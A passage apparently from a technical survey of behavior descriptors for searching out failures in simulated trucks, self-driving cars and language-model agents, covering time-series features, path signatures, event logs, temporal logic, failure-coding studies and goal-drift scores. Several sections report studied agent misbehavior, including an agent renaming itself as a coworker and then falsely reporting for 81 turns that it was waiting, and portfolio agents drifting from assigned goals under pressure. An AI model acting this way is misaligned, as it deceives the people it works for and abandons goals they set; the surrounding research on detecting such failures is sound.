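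A sudden jump can produce a steep slope, just as a drift can. If the truck jumped from 0 to 4 decimeters halfway through the 1,000 steps and stayed there, the fitted slope would be 0.006 decimeters per step, which is steeper than the drift's. The largest one-step change should distinguish the two, but over 1,000 readings, noise alone typically produces a one-step change of about 2.4 decimeters. Comparing the averages of adjacent 50-step windows reduces the largest change to roughly half a decimeter for the drifting truck and leaves the lasting jump at about 4. It also shrinks a two-step slip to 0.16 decimeters, so a tester who wants to catch both slips and drifts needs to measure change on more than one time scale.

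### Peak time, autocorrelation and cumulative sums

A tester can also record when the signal first reaches its maximum. This separates A (step 2) from B (step 8), but not A from C or D from F. The measure is unreliable for long excursions. A little noise could move the maximum of C to any step from 2 to 9, so repeats of the same failure would spread over most of the range.

Autocorrelation measures how similar a signal is to a delayed copy of itself. For a delay, or lag, of k steps it is

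r_k = Σ_t (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ_t (x_t − x̄)²

where the upper sum stops k steps before the end. At a lag of one step, D scores 0.70 and E scores −0.50, although they contain the same ten offsets. The drift's neighboring readings are similar, while the erratic truck keeps swinging from one side of its average to the other. A and B both score 0.35. B is exactly A played backward, and reversing a signal leaves its autocorrelation unchanged at every lag, so no choice of k can separate an early slip from a late one in this way.

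Cumulative-sum change detection accumulates small deviations until they become noticeable. The detector subtracts an allowance k from each reading, adds the result to a running total, and never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

It raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. The table uses k = 1 and h = 5.

| Rollout | First violation | Alarm | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
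| A, early slip | step 2 | step 3 | 6 |
| B, late slip with recovery | step 8 | step 9 | 6 |
| C, long excursion with late recovery | step 2 | step 3 | 24 |
| D, slow drift | step 9 | step 8 | 12 |
| E, erratic | step 4 | step 7 | 11 |
| F, sudden exit | step 9 | step 10 | 6 |

Only the drift sets off the alarm before it violates the lane rule, because the truck has already spent several steps at offsets of 2 and 3. The delay between violation and alarm is −1 step for the drift (D), 3 for E and 1 for the other four, which makes the delay a good descriptor for drift in particular. In the longer example with a drift of 0.004 per step, the alarm would come at step 300 without noise and usually somewhat earlier with it. At step 300, the truck would be about 1.2 decimeters off center, and it would reach the limit about 700 steps later.

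The result depends on the allowance k. If k were 3, the total for D would stay at zero until step 9, and the run would end without an alarm. A tester has to decide in advance how large an offset is harmless, and a drift that never exceeds this allowance leaves the total at zero.

### Standard feature sets

A tester can use a feature set assembled by time-series researchers instead of choosing features by hand. The largest, hctsa, computes more than 7,700 features per signal, and a popular reduced set, catch22, keeps 22 of them. According to *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of time-series classification, catch22's designers first dropped features that are sensitive to a signal's mean and variance or that often could not be calculated. They then formed 22 clusters and chose one feature from each for its accuracy, speed and ease of interpretation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Time-Series Feature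 Sets* (2021) reports that the selection drew on 93 classification tasks.

Signals that are similar under the reduced set, catch22, tend to be similar under the full set too. *CompEngine* (2019), which describes an online library of time series, reports a correlation of 0.77 between distances in the two sets.

Several of the 22 features are directly relevant to the truck. The list in *A feature-based information-theoretic approach for detecting interpretable, long-timescale pairwise interactions* (2024) includes the timing of unusually high values, the lag at which autocorrelation has decayed, the proportion of large one-step changes, and the share of the signal's power in its slowest fluctuations. The timing of high values should separate A from B, and a drift would raise the share of power in slow fluctuations. A late recovery made in one large step out of 3,000 would hardly change the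 proportion of large steps.

The main difficulty for a tester is that catch22 largely ignores a signal's size. *Beyond Mean Frametime* (2026), a study of display timing, points out that the program first rescales every signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so most of its features describe only the signal's shape. A truck that slips by 0.4 decimeters at steps 2 and 3 therefore gets the same 22 numbers as A, which slips by 4, although only A leaves its lane. A version called catch24 restores the mean and standard deviation and would separate the two trucks. For a truck that stays exactly on center, the standard deviation is 0, so the rescaling would divide by zero.

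The tsfeatures package, which *Novel Features for Time Series Analysis* (2021) uses for comparison, includes measures of a trend's strength, linearity and curvature, and of "spikiness". These all seem well suited to distinguishing drifts from sudden exits. Another set, tsfresh, extracts around 800 features per signal, according to *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025).

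These totals are for one signal. The humanoid in *DreamTest* has 47 joint readings, so catch22 would describe each rollout with 1,034 numbers. tsfresh would use about 37,600, far more than the 14,100 joint readings in the rollout itself. catch22's designers chose its features for how well they separate labeled classes. The same features may not separate failures nobody has seen yet, so a tester would have to check this on known examples.

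### A driving tester based on temporal features

Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023) built *BehAVExplor*, a tester that groups a car's behavior by features of this kind. They tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, by changing the routes and speeds of the other vehicles around it. The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of these vehicles, so the tests did not cover its perception. A run failed if the car collided, touched a line it must not cross, or did not reach its destination.

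The program turns each run into a string of symbols:

1. It interpolates the record so that the states are exactly 0.1 seconds apart.
2. It slides a window of ten states, or one second, along the record. For each motion variable, such as speed or heading, it computes eight statistics: the mean, minimum, maximum, average change, average absolute change, variance, non-linearity and complexity.
3. It groups the windows from all stored runs into ten clusters with K-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest cluster center.
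4. It replaces each window by the number of its cluster.

A run that starts with steady driving and then brakes might become the string 3 3 3 3 7 7 7. The distance between two runs is the Hamming distance over the steps both strings have, plus the difference in length, all divided by the longer string's length. Cheng and colleagues rejected dynamic time warping because it gave a distance of 0 between a car stuck behind a slow vehicle and a car driving normally.

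The program keeps the scenario of a non-failing run as a parent for new scenarios if the run's distance to every stored run is greater than 0.4, or if the run came closer to a violation than its parent did. It stores all failed runs in a separate collection without any comparison. The program therefore uses the descriptor to guide the search without losing failures, whereas MAP-Elites lost some in the truck example.

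Cheng and colleagues did five 12-hour runs of the tester on each of four driving tasks. They sorted the failures by hand according to the car's behavior and the reason for the violation. The table gives averages per run. "Unguided" means the same tester without the behavior descriptor.

| Task | Failures, full tester | Failures, unguided | Kinds, full tester | Kinds, unguided | Kinds, random testing |
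|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across an intersection | 63.6 | 68.8 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Left turn | 78.0 | 87.8 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Following a lane | 50.2 | 58.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Changing lanes | 51.6 | 66.0 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

(The paper prints 61.6 for the full tester's lane-changing failures, but the three categories add up to 51.6.)

The unguided tester found more failures but fewer kinds of failure in every task, and even random testing found slightly more kinds than it did. Over all runs, the full tester found 16 kinds, compared with 12 for AVFuzzer, the best existing method. In one of these kinds, which resembles a failed recovery, Apollo steers sharply to overtake but then straightens too weakly, and the car ends up driving along the edge of its lane.

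These results are unusually relevant to failure search because they are counts of the kinds of failure in a single finished system, not measures of progress on a task. The hand sorting also does not rely on the tester's own descriptor, although the tester's designers did it.

Removing the whole descriptor shows that it helps, but not that its temporal features are responsible. Cheng and colleagues tested the temporal features more directly by varying the window length on the first task. With windows of 1, 5, 10 and 15 states, the tester found 5, 7, 10 and 8 kinds of failure, respectively. A window of one state contains no information about change, so the increase from 5 to 10 suggests that temporal features help. But this evidence comes from one task, and the difference between 10 and 8 may well be due to chance.

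The design would probably miss both slow drifts and brief slips. Over a ten-state window, the drift in the noise example is 0.07 standard errors from zero, so the change statistics could not detect it. The window's mean shifts as the truck moves off center, but ten clusters have to cover all of the car's driving, and an offset of a few decimeters is unlikely to get its own cluster. A two-second slip affects at most 29 windows, while a 30-second run counts as new only if more than 120 of its 300 symbols differ. The program could still keep the scenario for coming close to a violation, but not for its behavior.

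### Later driving testers

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) introduces Causal-Fuzzer, which measures diversity through causal links between the scene, the car's actions and the resulting violation. Two scenarios should then not look different just because one has a vehicle in the opposite lane that doesn't affect the car's actions. In tests on Apollo, violation diversity rose by 134.09% and coverage of scene-action combinations rose by 22.06%. Both measures come from the same causal framework as the method, so they are weaker evidence than a count of failures sorted by hand.

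*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Kochenderfer, 2026) describes failures of a commercial self-driving truck by the noise that led to them. Two search methods look for noise sequences that end in a simulated collision, and principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces each sequence to a few weighted sums over its time steps. The fitted slope is also a weighted sum over time steps, but its weights are fixed in advance. PCA derives its weights from the failures, so they also show which moments mattered most. After grouping the failures, Kochenderfer converts the groups back into typical noise sequences, which reproduce failures in the same scenario and in similar ones. A tester could use this check for other descriptors too, since a group whose typical sequence doesn't reproduce its failure probably mixes different kinds of failure.

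It is still hard to say which of these testers describes behavior best. Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026) note in *Drivora* that the simulator *BehAVExplor* ran on is no longer supported, which makes the tester difficult to reuse. Their platform brings 12 driving systems and five testing methods together on one simulator, but they have so far published only demonstrations and leave a systematic comparison to future work.

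### Path signatures

All the features so far require someone to decide which aspects of a signal matter. The path signature instead produces a systematic list of numbers that describes a path in more and more detail. Chevyrev and Kormilitzin (2016), in *A Primer on the Signature Method in Machine Learning*, define it with iterated integrals. For a path X with several channels, such as offset and steering angle, the first three levels are

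S(i) = ∫ dXⁱ = Xⁱ(T) − Xⁱ(0)

S(i, j) = ∫∫ dXⁱ(r) dXʲ(s), over all r < s

S(i, j, k) = ∫∫∫ dXⁱ(q) dXʲ(r) dXᵏ(s), over all q < r < s

Level 1 is the net change in each channel. Level 2 takes every pair of moments, multiplies the change in channel i at the earlier moment by the change in channel j at the later one, and adds up the products. Level 3 does the same with three moments. The levels continue without end, so in practice a program stops at some level.

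The order of the indices records which channel moved first. Suppose a truck's steering angle goes from 0 to 1 and only then does its offset go from 0 to 4. S(steering, offset) is 4 and S(offset, steering) is 0. If the offset changes first, the values are swapped. Half the difference between them, called the Lévy area, is 2 in one case and −2 in the other. This could help a tester decide whether the controller steered the truck out of its lane or reacted to something that had pushed it. (The tester should use the size of the steering angle without its direction, because a correction to the opposite side would reverse the sign.)

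The signature is much less informative for a single channel because, as Chevyrev and Kormilitzin point out, level k is just the net change to the power of k, divided by k factorial. The truck's offset gives only zeros for A, B and C, and 4, 8, 10.67 and so on for D, E and F. Adding more levels therefore produces the same groups as the final offset alone.

*Calculation of Iterated-Integral Signatures and Log Signatures* (2017) notes that a path's signature stays the same if you add a section and then backtrack exactly over it, or if you change the speed. The full signature loses very little else. *Lecture notes on rough paths and applications to machine learning* (2024) explains that the iterated integrals determine a path up to "tree-like equivalence", which essentially means up to such retraced sections. But a retraced section may be the failure a tester is looking for. For example, a robot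 that drives into a dead end and backs out along the same line has the same signature as one that never went in.

### Adding time as a channel

A path that includes time as a channel cannot retrace itself, because time only increases. The table shows three terms for the truck, where t is time, from 0 to 9, and x is offset. Straight lines join the readings.

| Rollout | Level 1: S(x) | Level 2: S(x, t) | Level 3: S(x, t, t) |
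|---|---|---|---|
| A, early slip | 0 | 8 | 60 |
| B, late slip with recovery | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| C, long excursion with late recovery | 0 | 32 | 144 |
| D, slow drift | 4 | 18 | 50.7 |
| E, erratic | 4 | 18 | 76.7 |
| F, sudden exit | 4 | 6 | 4.7 |

S(x, t) is the area under the offset curve, measured from its starting value. Together with the net change, it gives the groups {A, B}, {C}, {D, E} and {F}. These are the same groups that the average and final value gave earlier, because the area divided by the duration is essentially the average.

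Level 3 separates all six. S(x, t, t) is the same area with each moment weighted by the time remaining in the run. A's slip, with an average of 7.5 steps left, scores 8 × 7.5 = 60, while B's scores 8 × 1.5 = 12. For a long rollout, this term and the area together determine the fitted slope. A tester with only one signal could therefore get most of the benefit by computing the final value, average and slope directly. The signature adds more when there are several signals whose order matters.

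With d channels, the signature up to level K has

d + d² + … + dᴷ = (dᴷ⁺¹ − d) / (d − 1)

terms. That is 14 for two channels up to level 3, 39 for three channels and 1,110 for ten. The *DreamTest* humanoid, with 47 joint readings and time, would need 112,944, about eight times the size of its original record. Many of these terms are redundant. For example, S(x, t) and S(t, x) always add up to S(x) · S(t). The log signature removes this redundancy and contains the same information in fewer numbers, which reduces the 14 terms for the truck to five.

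Even with time added, the signature ignores the starting point, so a truck that drives 4 decimeters off center throughout has the same signature as one that stays in the middle. The tester can prevent this by adding the starting offset to the descriptor. Long rollouts also dilute the area of a brief slip, just as they dilute its effect on an average. A truck that returns to its lane ten steps before the end differs clearly from one that never returns, but only because level 1 contains the final offset.

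### The signature as a novelty-search descriptor

Paolo (2022), in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, tested signatures in novelty search. A simulated robot had to collect six balls in a maze, one at a time, and bring them back to its starting place. The experiment compared four descriptors:

| Descriptor | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Final position | 2 |
| Position at five equally spaced moments | 10 |
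| Signature of the positions, up to level 5 | 62 |
| Signature of the positions and time, up to level 5 | 363 |

Paolo ran each version 15 times and measured how much of the maze the robots had covered at 100 moments during each run. As expected, using only the final position gave the best coverage at the end, but the robots took longer to spread out. They covered almost 80% of the maze after 30% of the run with five positions, but needed more than half the run to do so with the final position alone.

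The signatures also spread the robots out early. The signature without time was ahead of the five positions at generation 500, but by generation 2,500 it was statistically indistinguishable from them, and the signature with time was significantly worse. Five positions also led to the most balls collected, while the final position led to fewer than one on average.

Paolo suspected that distances become less meaningful with so many numbers, and tried signatures only up to level 2, which have 6 numbers without time and 12 with it. Toward the end of the run, coverage improved for the signatures without time but hardly changed for those with it. The five positions still did best over most of the run. The shorter signatures may have lost too much information about the path. Paolo also suggests that signatures encourage variety that is irrelevant to the task.

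The experiment used only one environment, and its coverage measure counts positions, which favors descriptors made of positions. It also didn't test whether signatures separate failures. Five sampled positions would miss any slip between two samples, while a signature that includes time would at least register the slip's area. Still, a tester with one or two signals has little reason to start with a signature of 363 numbers when a slope, an average and a largest step already separate the six trucks.

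## Counting and timing events

A two-step mistake barely changes the average or slope of a 3,000-step rollout. In an event log, it takes up one line, however long the rollout is. The tester chooses a condition, such as "the truck is out of its lane", and a program lists only the periods when that condition is met, with the first and last step of each.

### From a signal to an event log

For the truck, a step meets the condition when the offset is 4 or more. Each unbroken stretch of these steps counts as one violation. The descriptor consists of a few numbers taken from the log.

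| Rollout | Violations | First onset | Steps in violation | In its lane at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early slip | 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| B, late slip with recovery | 1 | 8 | 2 | yes |
| C, long excursion with late recovery | 1 | 2 | 8 | yes |
| D, slow drift | 1 | 9 | 2 | no |
| E, erratic | 2 | 4 | 2 | no |
| F, sudden exit | 1 | 9 | 2 | no |

The number of violations separates only E from the rest. Adding the first onset separates the early slip from the late one, and adding the steps in violation separates C, the late recovery, from A. But the slow drift and the sudden exit match in every column, because they differ only before the violation starts.

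A second condition, a warning level at an offset of 2, solves this problem. D reaches the warning level at step 5 and the limit at step 9, so it spends four steps in between. F jumps past both levels at once and spends none. More frequent readings erased the difference between D and F under dynamic time warping, but they would not here, because F would still move from the warning level to the limit in a moment.

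The tester has to decide which warning to count from. E first reaches the warning level at step 2, two steps before its first violation, but it drops back to 1 in between. In a rollout of thousands of steps, the first warning may be unrelated to a violation much later. Counting from the last time the truck entered the warning zone gives 0 steps for E and still gives 4 for D.

### Noise and repeated events

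Noise can turn one event into many. In the earlier example of a slow drift with independent noise, the readings jump back and forth across the limit for hundreds of steps, and a simple threshold records a new violation each time. One common remedy is a minimum duration, which ignores any violation shorter than a set number of steps. Another is a separate reset level, which keeps a violation open until the offset falls well below the limit. The table shows what each would typically log if the recording continued until the truck was far outside its lane.

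| Rule | Violations logged | First onset |
|---|---|---|
| Any reading of 4 or more | about 70 | around step 730 |
| At least three such readings in a row | about 23 | around step 940 |
| Reset only at 1 or less | 1 | around step 730 |
| Three in a row and reset at 1 or less | 1 | around step 940 |

The truck's true offset reaches the limit at step 1,000. The reset level corrects the count and the minimum duration improves the onset estimate, so using both makes sense.

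Each remedy can also hide useful information. E's two violations last one step each, so requiring violations to last at least two steps would leave the log empty even though the run failed. A tester should therefore check the requirement on the original record and use the filtered events only for the descriptor. If a truck swings between offsets of 2 and 4 five times, a reset level of 1 would merge the swings into a single long violation, although their repetition may be the best clue to the fault.

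### Writing events in temporal logic

Temporal logic can state these definitions exactly by attaching a time interval to each operator. In the usual notation, G means "always" and F means "eventually", so G₍₀,₂₎ covers the current step and the next two. (The bounds are inclusive here.) With x for the offset, three useful conditions are:

| Formula | Meaning | True for |
|---|---|---|
| F G₍₀,₂₎ (x ≥ 4) | At some point, the truck is out of its lane for three steps in a row | C |
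| G F₍₀,₃₎ (x < 4) | From every step, the truck is in its lane again within three steps | all except C |
| F [ G₍₀,₃₎ (2 ≤ x < 4) and F₍₄,₄₎ (x ≥ 4) ] | Four steps in the warning zone lead straight into a violation | D |

These answers are only true or false. Robustness, which appeared earlier as a measure of severity for the lane rule, gives the margin by which a rollout meets or misses any such formula. A comparison such as x < 4 has the margin 4 − x. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its interval, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two, and "not" reverses the sign. For the second formula in the table, this gives

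ρ = min over t of [ max over s from t to t + 3 of (4 − x_s) ]

where t runs from 1 to 7 so that the interval always fits in the record. The result is 4 for A, B and F, 3 for E, 1 for D and 0 for C. The late recovery fails the rule. The slow drift passes, but only narrowly, because its offset never falls below 3 in the last four steps.

Robustness therefore separates D from F here, which the true-or-false answer does not. But if both trucks stayed out of their lanes for two more steps, both would score 0. Robustness also depends only on the worst moment, not on when it occurred, so A and B have the same value.

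### Clustering by the parameters of a formula

A tester may not know which threshold and duration to choose. *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016) starts from a template, a formula that leaves these numbers as unknown parameters. It finds the values at which a given rollout only just satisfies the formula and uses them as features. The template has to be monotonic, meaning that raising a parameter can only make the formula easier to satisfy or only make it harder. A program can then find each value quickly by repeatedly halving the range.

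A suitable template for the truck is "at some point, the offset stays at h or more for w steps". For each rollout and each h, the table shows the largest w that satisfies the template.

| Rollout | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C, long excursion with late recovery | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D, slow drift | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| E, erratic | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

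Each row is a boundary between parameter values that make the formula true and values that make it false. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduce the boundary to one point by ranking the parameters. If h comes first, the program finds the highest h and then the longest w, which gives h = 4 and w = 2 for both D and F, so the slow drift merges with the sudden exit. If w comes first, D becomes h = 1 and w = 8 while F doesn't change, so the two stay separate.

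Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues grouped the resulting points with standard clustering programs. In one test, their template for overshoot after a lane change had one parameter for how far the car overshot and another for how soon. Clustering separated cars that overshot slightly, cars that overshot a lot and cars that failed to follow the intended path. Dynamic time warping put a small and a large overshoot together because the cars had behaved alike before the lane change. In another test, on student programs for steering a robot around an obstacle, the method found three kinds of failure. Some robots never got past the obstacle, and the others passed it but failed in two ways to turn back to their original direction.

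A template can also merge different behaviors, as one did in highway data on 896 vehicles that changed lanes. Its parameters measured how long drivers stayed in each of three lanes before leaving. One cluster of 115 vehicles included a driver who stayed in a lane for about a minute and another who wove quickly between lanes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues noticed this when they looked at typical members of the cluster, and they needed a second method to split it.

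In a follow-up study, *Time-Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) compare whole boundaries instead of ranking the parameters. They use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a point on either boundary and the nearest point on the other. This distance would separate D from F in the truck example. From 5,979 recordings of highway speeds, they first picked out 765 possible slowdowns using a method that needs less computation, then kept the 390 whose boundaries were close to that of an idealized slowdown.

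The result of comparing whole boundaries still depends on the template. The template for highway speeds was "from time τ to the end, the speed stays below h". By design, it treats a car that stops and then accelerates away as similar to a car that never met any traffic, since both end up moving freely. A tester who used this template would group runs that recover late with faultless runs.

### The order of events

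Two rollouts can contain the same events in a different order. The route code in *What are my options?*, which adds a digit each time an agent enters a new cell, preserves this order. We can apply the idea to the truck by dividing the offsets into three regions: safe (0 and 1), warning (2 and 3) and violation (4).

| Rollout | Regions in order |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | safe, violation, safe |
| D, slow drift | safe, warning, violation |
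| E, erratic | safe, warning, safe, violation, safe, warning, safe, warning, violation |
| F, sudden exit | safe, violation |

The order of regions separates the drift from the sudden exit but merges the late recovery with the two short slips, because the code does not record time. With more frequent readings, it would also merge D and F, since F would pass through the warning region too. Recording a region only after the truck has stayed there for a minimum time would prevent this. The onset and duration from the event log can then separate A, B and C.

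A fixed-length code can also miss late events in a long rollout. An erratic agent may change region hundreds of times, and a code with room for ten regions cannot record a recovery that happens after the tenth.

Chance can also change the code. *What are my options?* tested this effect on a simulated frozen lake where one move in ten slips sideways. It counted how often a policy completed each of two routes in 500 runs. The better of two quality-diversity searches that used the code found a policy that completed one route in 38.2% of runs, but found no reliable policy for the other. Training separately for each route raised the rates to 72.6% and 48.6%. Many runs of the same policy still left the intended route, so a tester who does not fix the random seed should expect repeats of one scenario to receive different codes.

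Some descriptors for agents that plan with language models ignore order. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places each planning style in a grid by two proportions. The first is the share of actions that gather information. The second counts only actions that advance the task, set it back or repeat something of little value, and is the share of those that advance it. An agent that makes six useful moves and then six repetitive ones scores 0.5 on the second measure, as does an agent that alternates between useful and repetitive moves, although only the first agent is stuck at the end. The system does use timing while an agent is running, returning to a saved state and switching to a different planning style if progress stalls for long enough.

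### Coding the failures of language-model agents

A language-model agent's rollout consists of messages, tool calls and their results. A program can log failed tool calls, but it can't detect a mistaken assumption with a numerical threshold. Someone has to read the rollout and mark where the error began.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, did this for 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that worked through a command line. The agents used seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each run, the coders marked three steps:

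- the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure,
- the lock-in, after which the agent never recovered, and
- the first visible sign that something was wrong.

Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, locked in by about step 12, and shown a visible sign by about step 16. Together, these three step numbers would make a useful descriptor because the benchmark's tests check only the final state and cannot distinguish an agent that had ten steps to correct an error from one that had two. However, lock-in means only that the coders saw no later recovery. A longer recording might have included one, so lock-in depends on where the rollout ends, just as F's event does.

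Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure in 95 runs of systems in which several agents work together. Their record has 38 fields, including the kind of fault, any evidence against it and any attempt to correct it. They sorted the origins by the stage of work:

| Stage at which the fault began | Runs |
|---|---|
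| Setting goals and permissions | 13 |
| Planning | 24 |
| Carrying out an action | 34 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Checking progress | 9 |
| Recovering from an error | 4 |
| Finishing the task | 1 |

Most of these faults were wrong decisions or made-up facts. Only 10 of the 95 began in the connection between an agent and its tools, so a log of failed tool calls would miss the origin of most failures. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run.

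The onset of a failure depends on how the coder defines it. In 88 of these runs, other researchers had already marked the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier in 37 of them. Either definition is acceptable, but a tester who mixed them would give similar failures different onsets.

Some events don't come from the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found these cases by searching the text automatically. A descriptor based on the final answer would group these cases with ordinary wrong answers.

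### Agreement between coders

If two coders mark different events in the same rollout, its descriptor depends on who read it. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching decisions and p_e is the share expected by chance. The correction matters when most events are rare, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people decided which of 17 error codes applied to each of 42 runs. They agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, but kappa was only 0.472, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. They disagreed on about two codes per run, so a descriptor made of all 17 codes would change in about two places if the other person did the coding.

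Other studies have compared language models with people or with each other. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares the names a person and a model give to failures in two collections, one from research papers and one from GitHub. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares how a person and a model label the activity at each step, such as planning or retrieving information, but covers only 56 steps. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two language models independently mark the steps a failure covers and then name its type.

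| Study | What the coders labeled | Coders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Key labels for each failure | two people | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Name of the failure | a person and a model | 0.72 and 0.81 |
| *AlphaDiana* | 17 error codes | two people | 0.47 |
| *BenchTrace* | Type of failure | two models | 0.23 to 0.64 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | Activity at each step | a person and a model | 0.11 to 0.43 |

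The highest agreement values may be partly due to the procedure, since both of Zhao and colleagues' coders started from the same draft by a language model, which probably made their answers more similar. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, initial agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and fine distinctions between types. A tester would probably do better with a few broad event types than with a long list.

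Agreement on timing also depends on how long an event lasts. *BenchTrace* counts two marked ranges as the same failure if the steps they share make up at least half of the steps that either range covers. Two coders' ranges still match if they agree on the end of a 100-step drift but place its start 30 steps apart, but not if they place a one-step error one step apart.

### Repeated errors and late corrections

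Counting repeated errors requires a rule for when one event ends and the next begins. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Counting each report as an error makes this run look very different from one with 40 such reports, although the cause might be the same. It makes more sense to record one wait of 81 turns, with the renaming and the misdirected message as separate earlier events. The wait should end only when the agent tries something else, much like the reset level for the truck.

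A late correction involves at least two events, the error and its repair, and the tester has to decide what counts as a repair. An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 31% of Wang and colleagues' runs, but no response removed the error. The recovery rate would therefore be 31% if noticing a problem counted as a recovery, and zero if the agent had to correct it. All of these runs failed, so successful repairs would be rarer than in ordinary use. A repair inside the agent may also be incomplete. If the waiting agent had gone back to an earlier saved state, its account would still have had the wrong name.

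Knowing how a run ended can influence where a coder places an error or a repair. To reduce this risk, coders in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of debates between language models, marked the round in which an error began without seeing the outcome. One of the errors was a failure to recover after a disagreement, which would be the opposite of a late correction in a tester's log.

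### Gradual change of goal

A gradual change of goal may have no single step that a coder could call the error, so researchers measure it with a running score. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a stock portfolio and told them either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and emails that pressured them to pursue the other goal. The drift score for actions is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the run under pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as 0.

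The experiments used four models from 2024 and 20 random seeds. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more insistent prompt reduced the drift significantly.

Like the truck's average offset, this score covers the whole run, so it does not reflect timing. If the budget is the same in each of ten quarters, an agent that chooses the wrong stocks only in quarters 2 and 3 gets the same score as one that abandons its goal in quarters 9 and 10.

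Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, calculate a separate score for each quarter t, so that it can return to zero when the agent recovers:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 · (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

The two terms in brackets are the amounts invested for and against the goal. When the agent has invested everything, the score is the misaligned share. An agent that invests nothing scores 0.5, the same as one that splits its money equally between the two kinds of stock.

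Apart from small fluctuations, the newer models in this study showed no drift in 30 quarters under pressure. Many drifted when they took over a portfolio and its history from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. When an agent inherits a problem, the first onset comes before the agent's first step, so it carries no information about that agent. The tester should instead record how long the agent takes to bring the score back to zero.

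Once every quarter has a score, a tester can define events as in the truck example, with a warning level above the normal fluctuations, a higher level for a violation, and a minimum duration for both. The time between crossing the two levels distinguishes gradual drift from a sudden change of goal. A fitted trend can help when the score is noisy.

Failures to act also need a deadline before they can be logged as events. In some tests, Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue a temporary goal first and then sell the stocks that no longer fit. If the agent keeps those stocks, there is no action to log. Their score for inaction compares the holdings at the end of the run with those of an undisturbed agent, so it cannot distinguish a late sale from a prompt one. Under a rule such as "sell within three quarters of the switch", the log would record a failure if the stocks were still unsold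 at the deadline, and a later sale would appear as a late correction.

The tester should also apply a threshold to each quarterly score before averaging. In one test, Menon and colleagues counted an agent as faithful to its goal if its average score over ten quarters was below 0.2. An agent that followed its goal for nine quarters and abandoned it completely in the tenth would average 0.1 and pass.

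## Descriptors learned from recorded rollouts

Learned descriptors, unlike event logs, don't require anyone to define the kinds of event to record. A program records many rollouts and trains a neural network to compress each recording into a short code, often of four or ten numbers, which serves as the descriptor. The code can capture differences nobody anticipated, but it can also leave out a brief failure, because the usual training method gives more weight to whatever takes up most of the recording.

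### AURORA

The network is usually an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a recording into a code, and its decoder produces an approximation of the recording from that code alone. Training adjusts both to make the approximation more accurate.

Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, tested AURORA (Autonomous Robots Realising their Abilities), an algorithm that trains its encoder while the search is running. It begins with random controllers and then repeats the following steps:

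1. The program picks controllers from the archive, makes modified copies, runs them and records sensor data from each run.
2. The encoder turns each recording into a code.
3. A controller enters the archive if its code is farther than a threshold d from the nearest stored code. A closer one can still replace its neighbor by scoring better.
4. At iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, the program trains the encoder further on the recordings of all stored controllers, then recomputes their codes.

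The gaps between training sessions widen because the archive changes quickly at first and slowly later on.

Retraining can stretch or shrink the whole behavior space, so a fixed threshold might admit nearly everything at one time and almost nothing at another. AURORA instead aims for a fixed number of stored controllers, N, and adjusts the threshold at every iteration:

d ← d · [1 + K · (n − N)]

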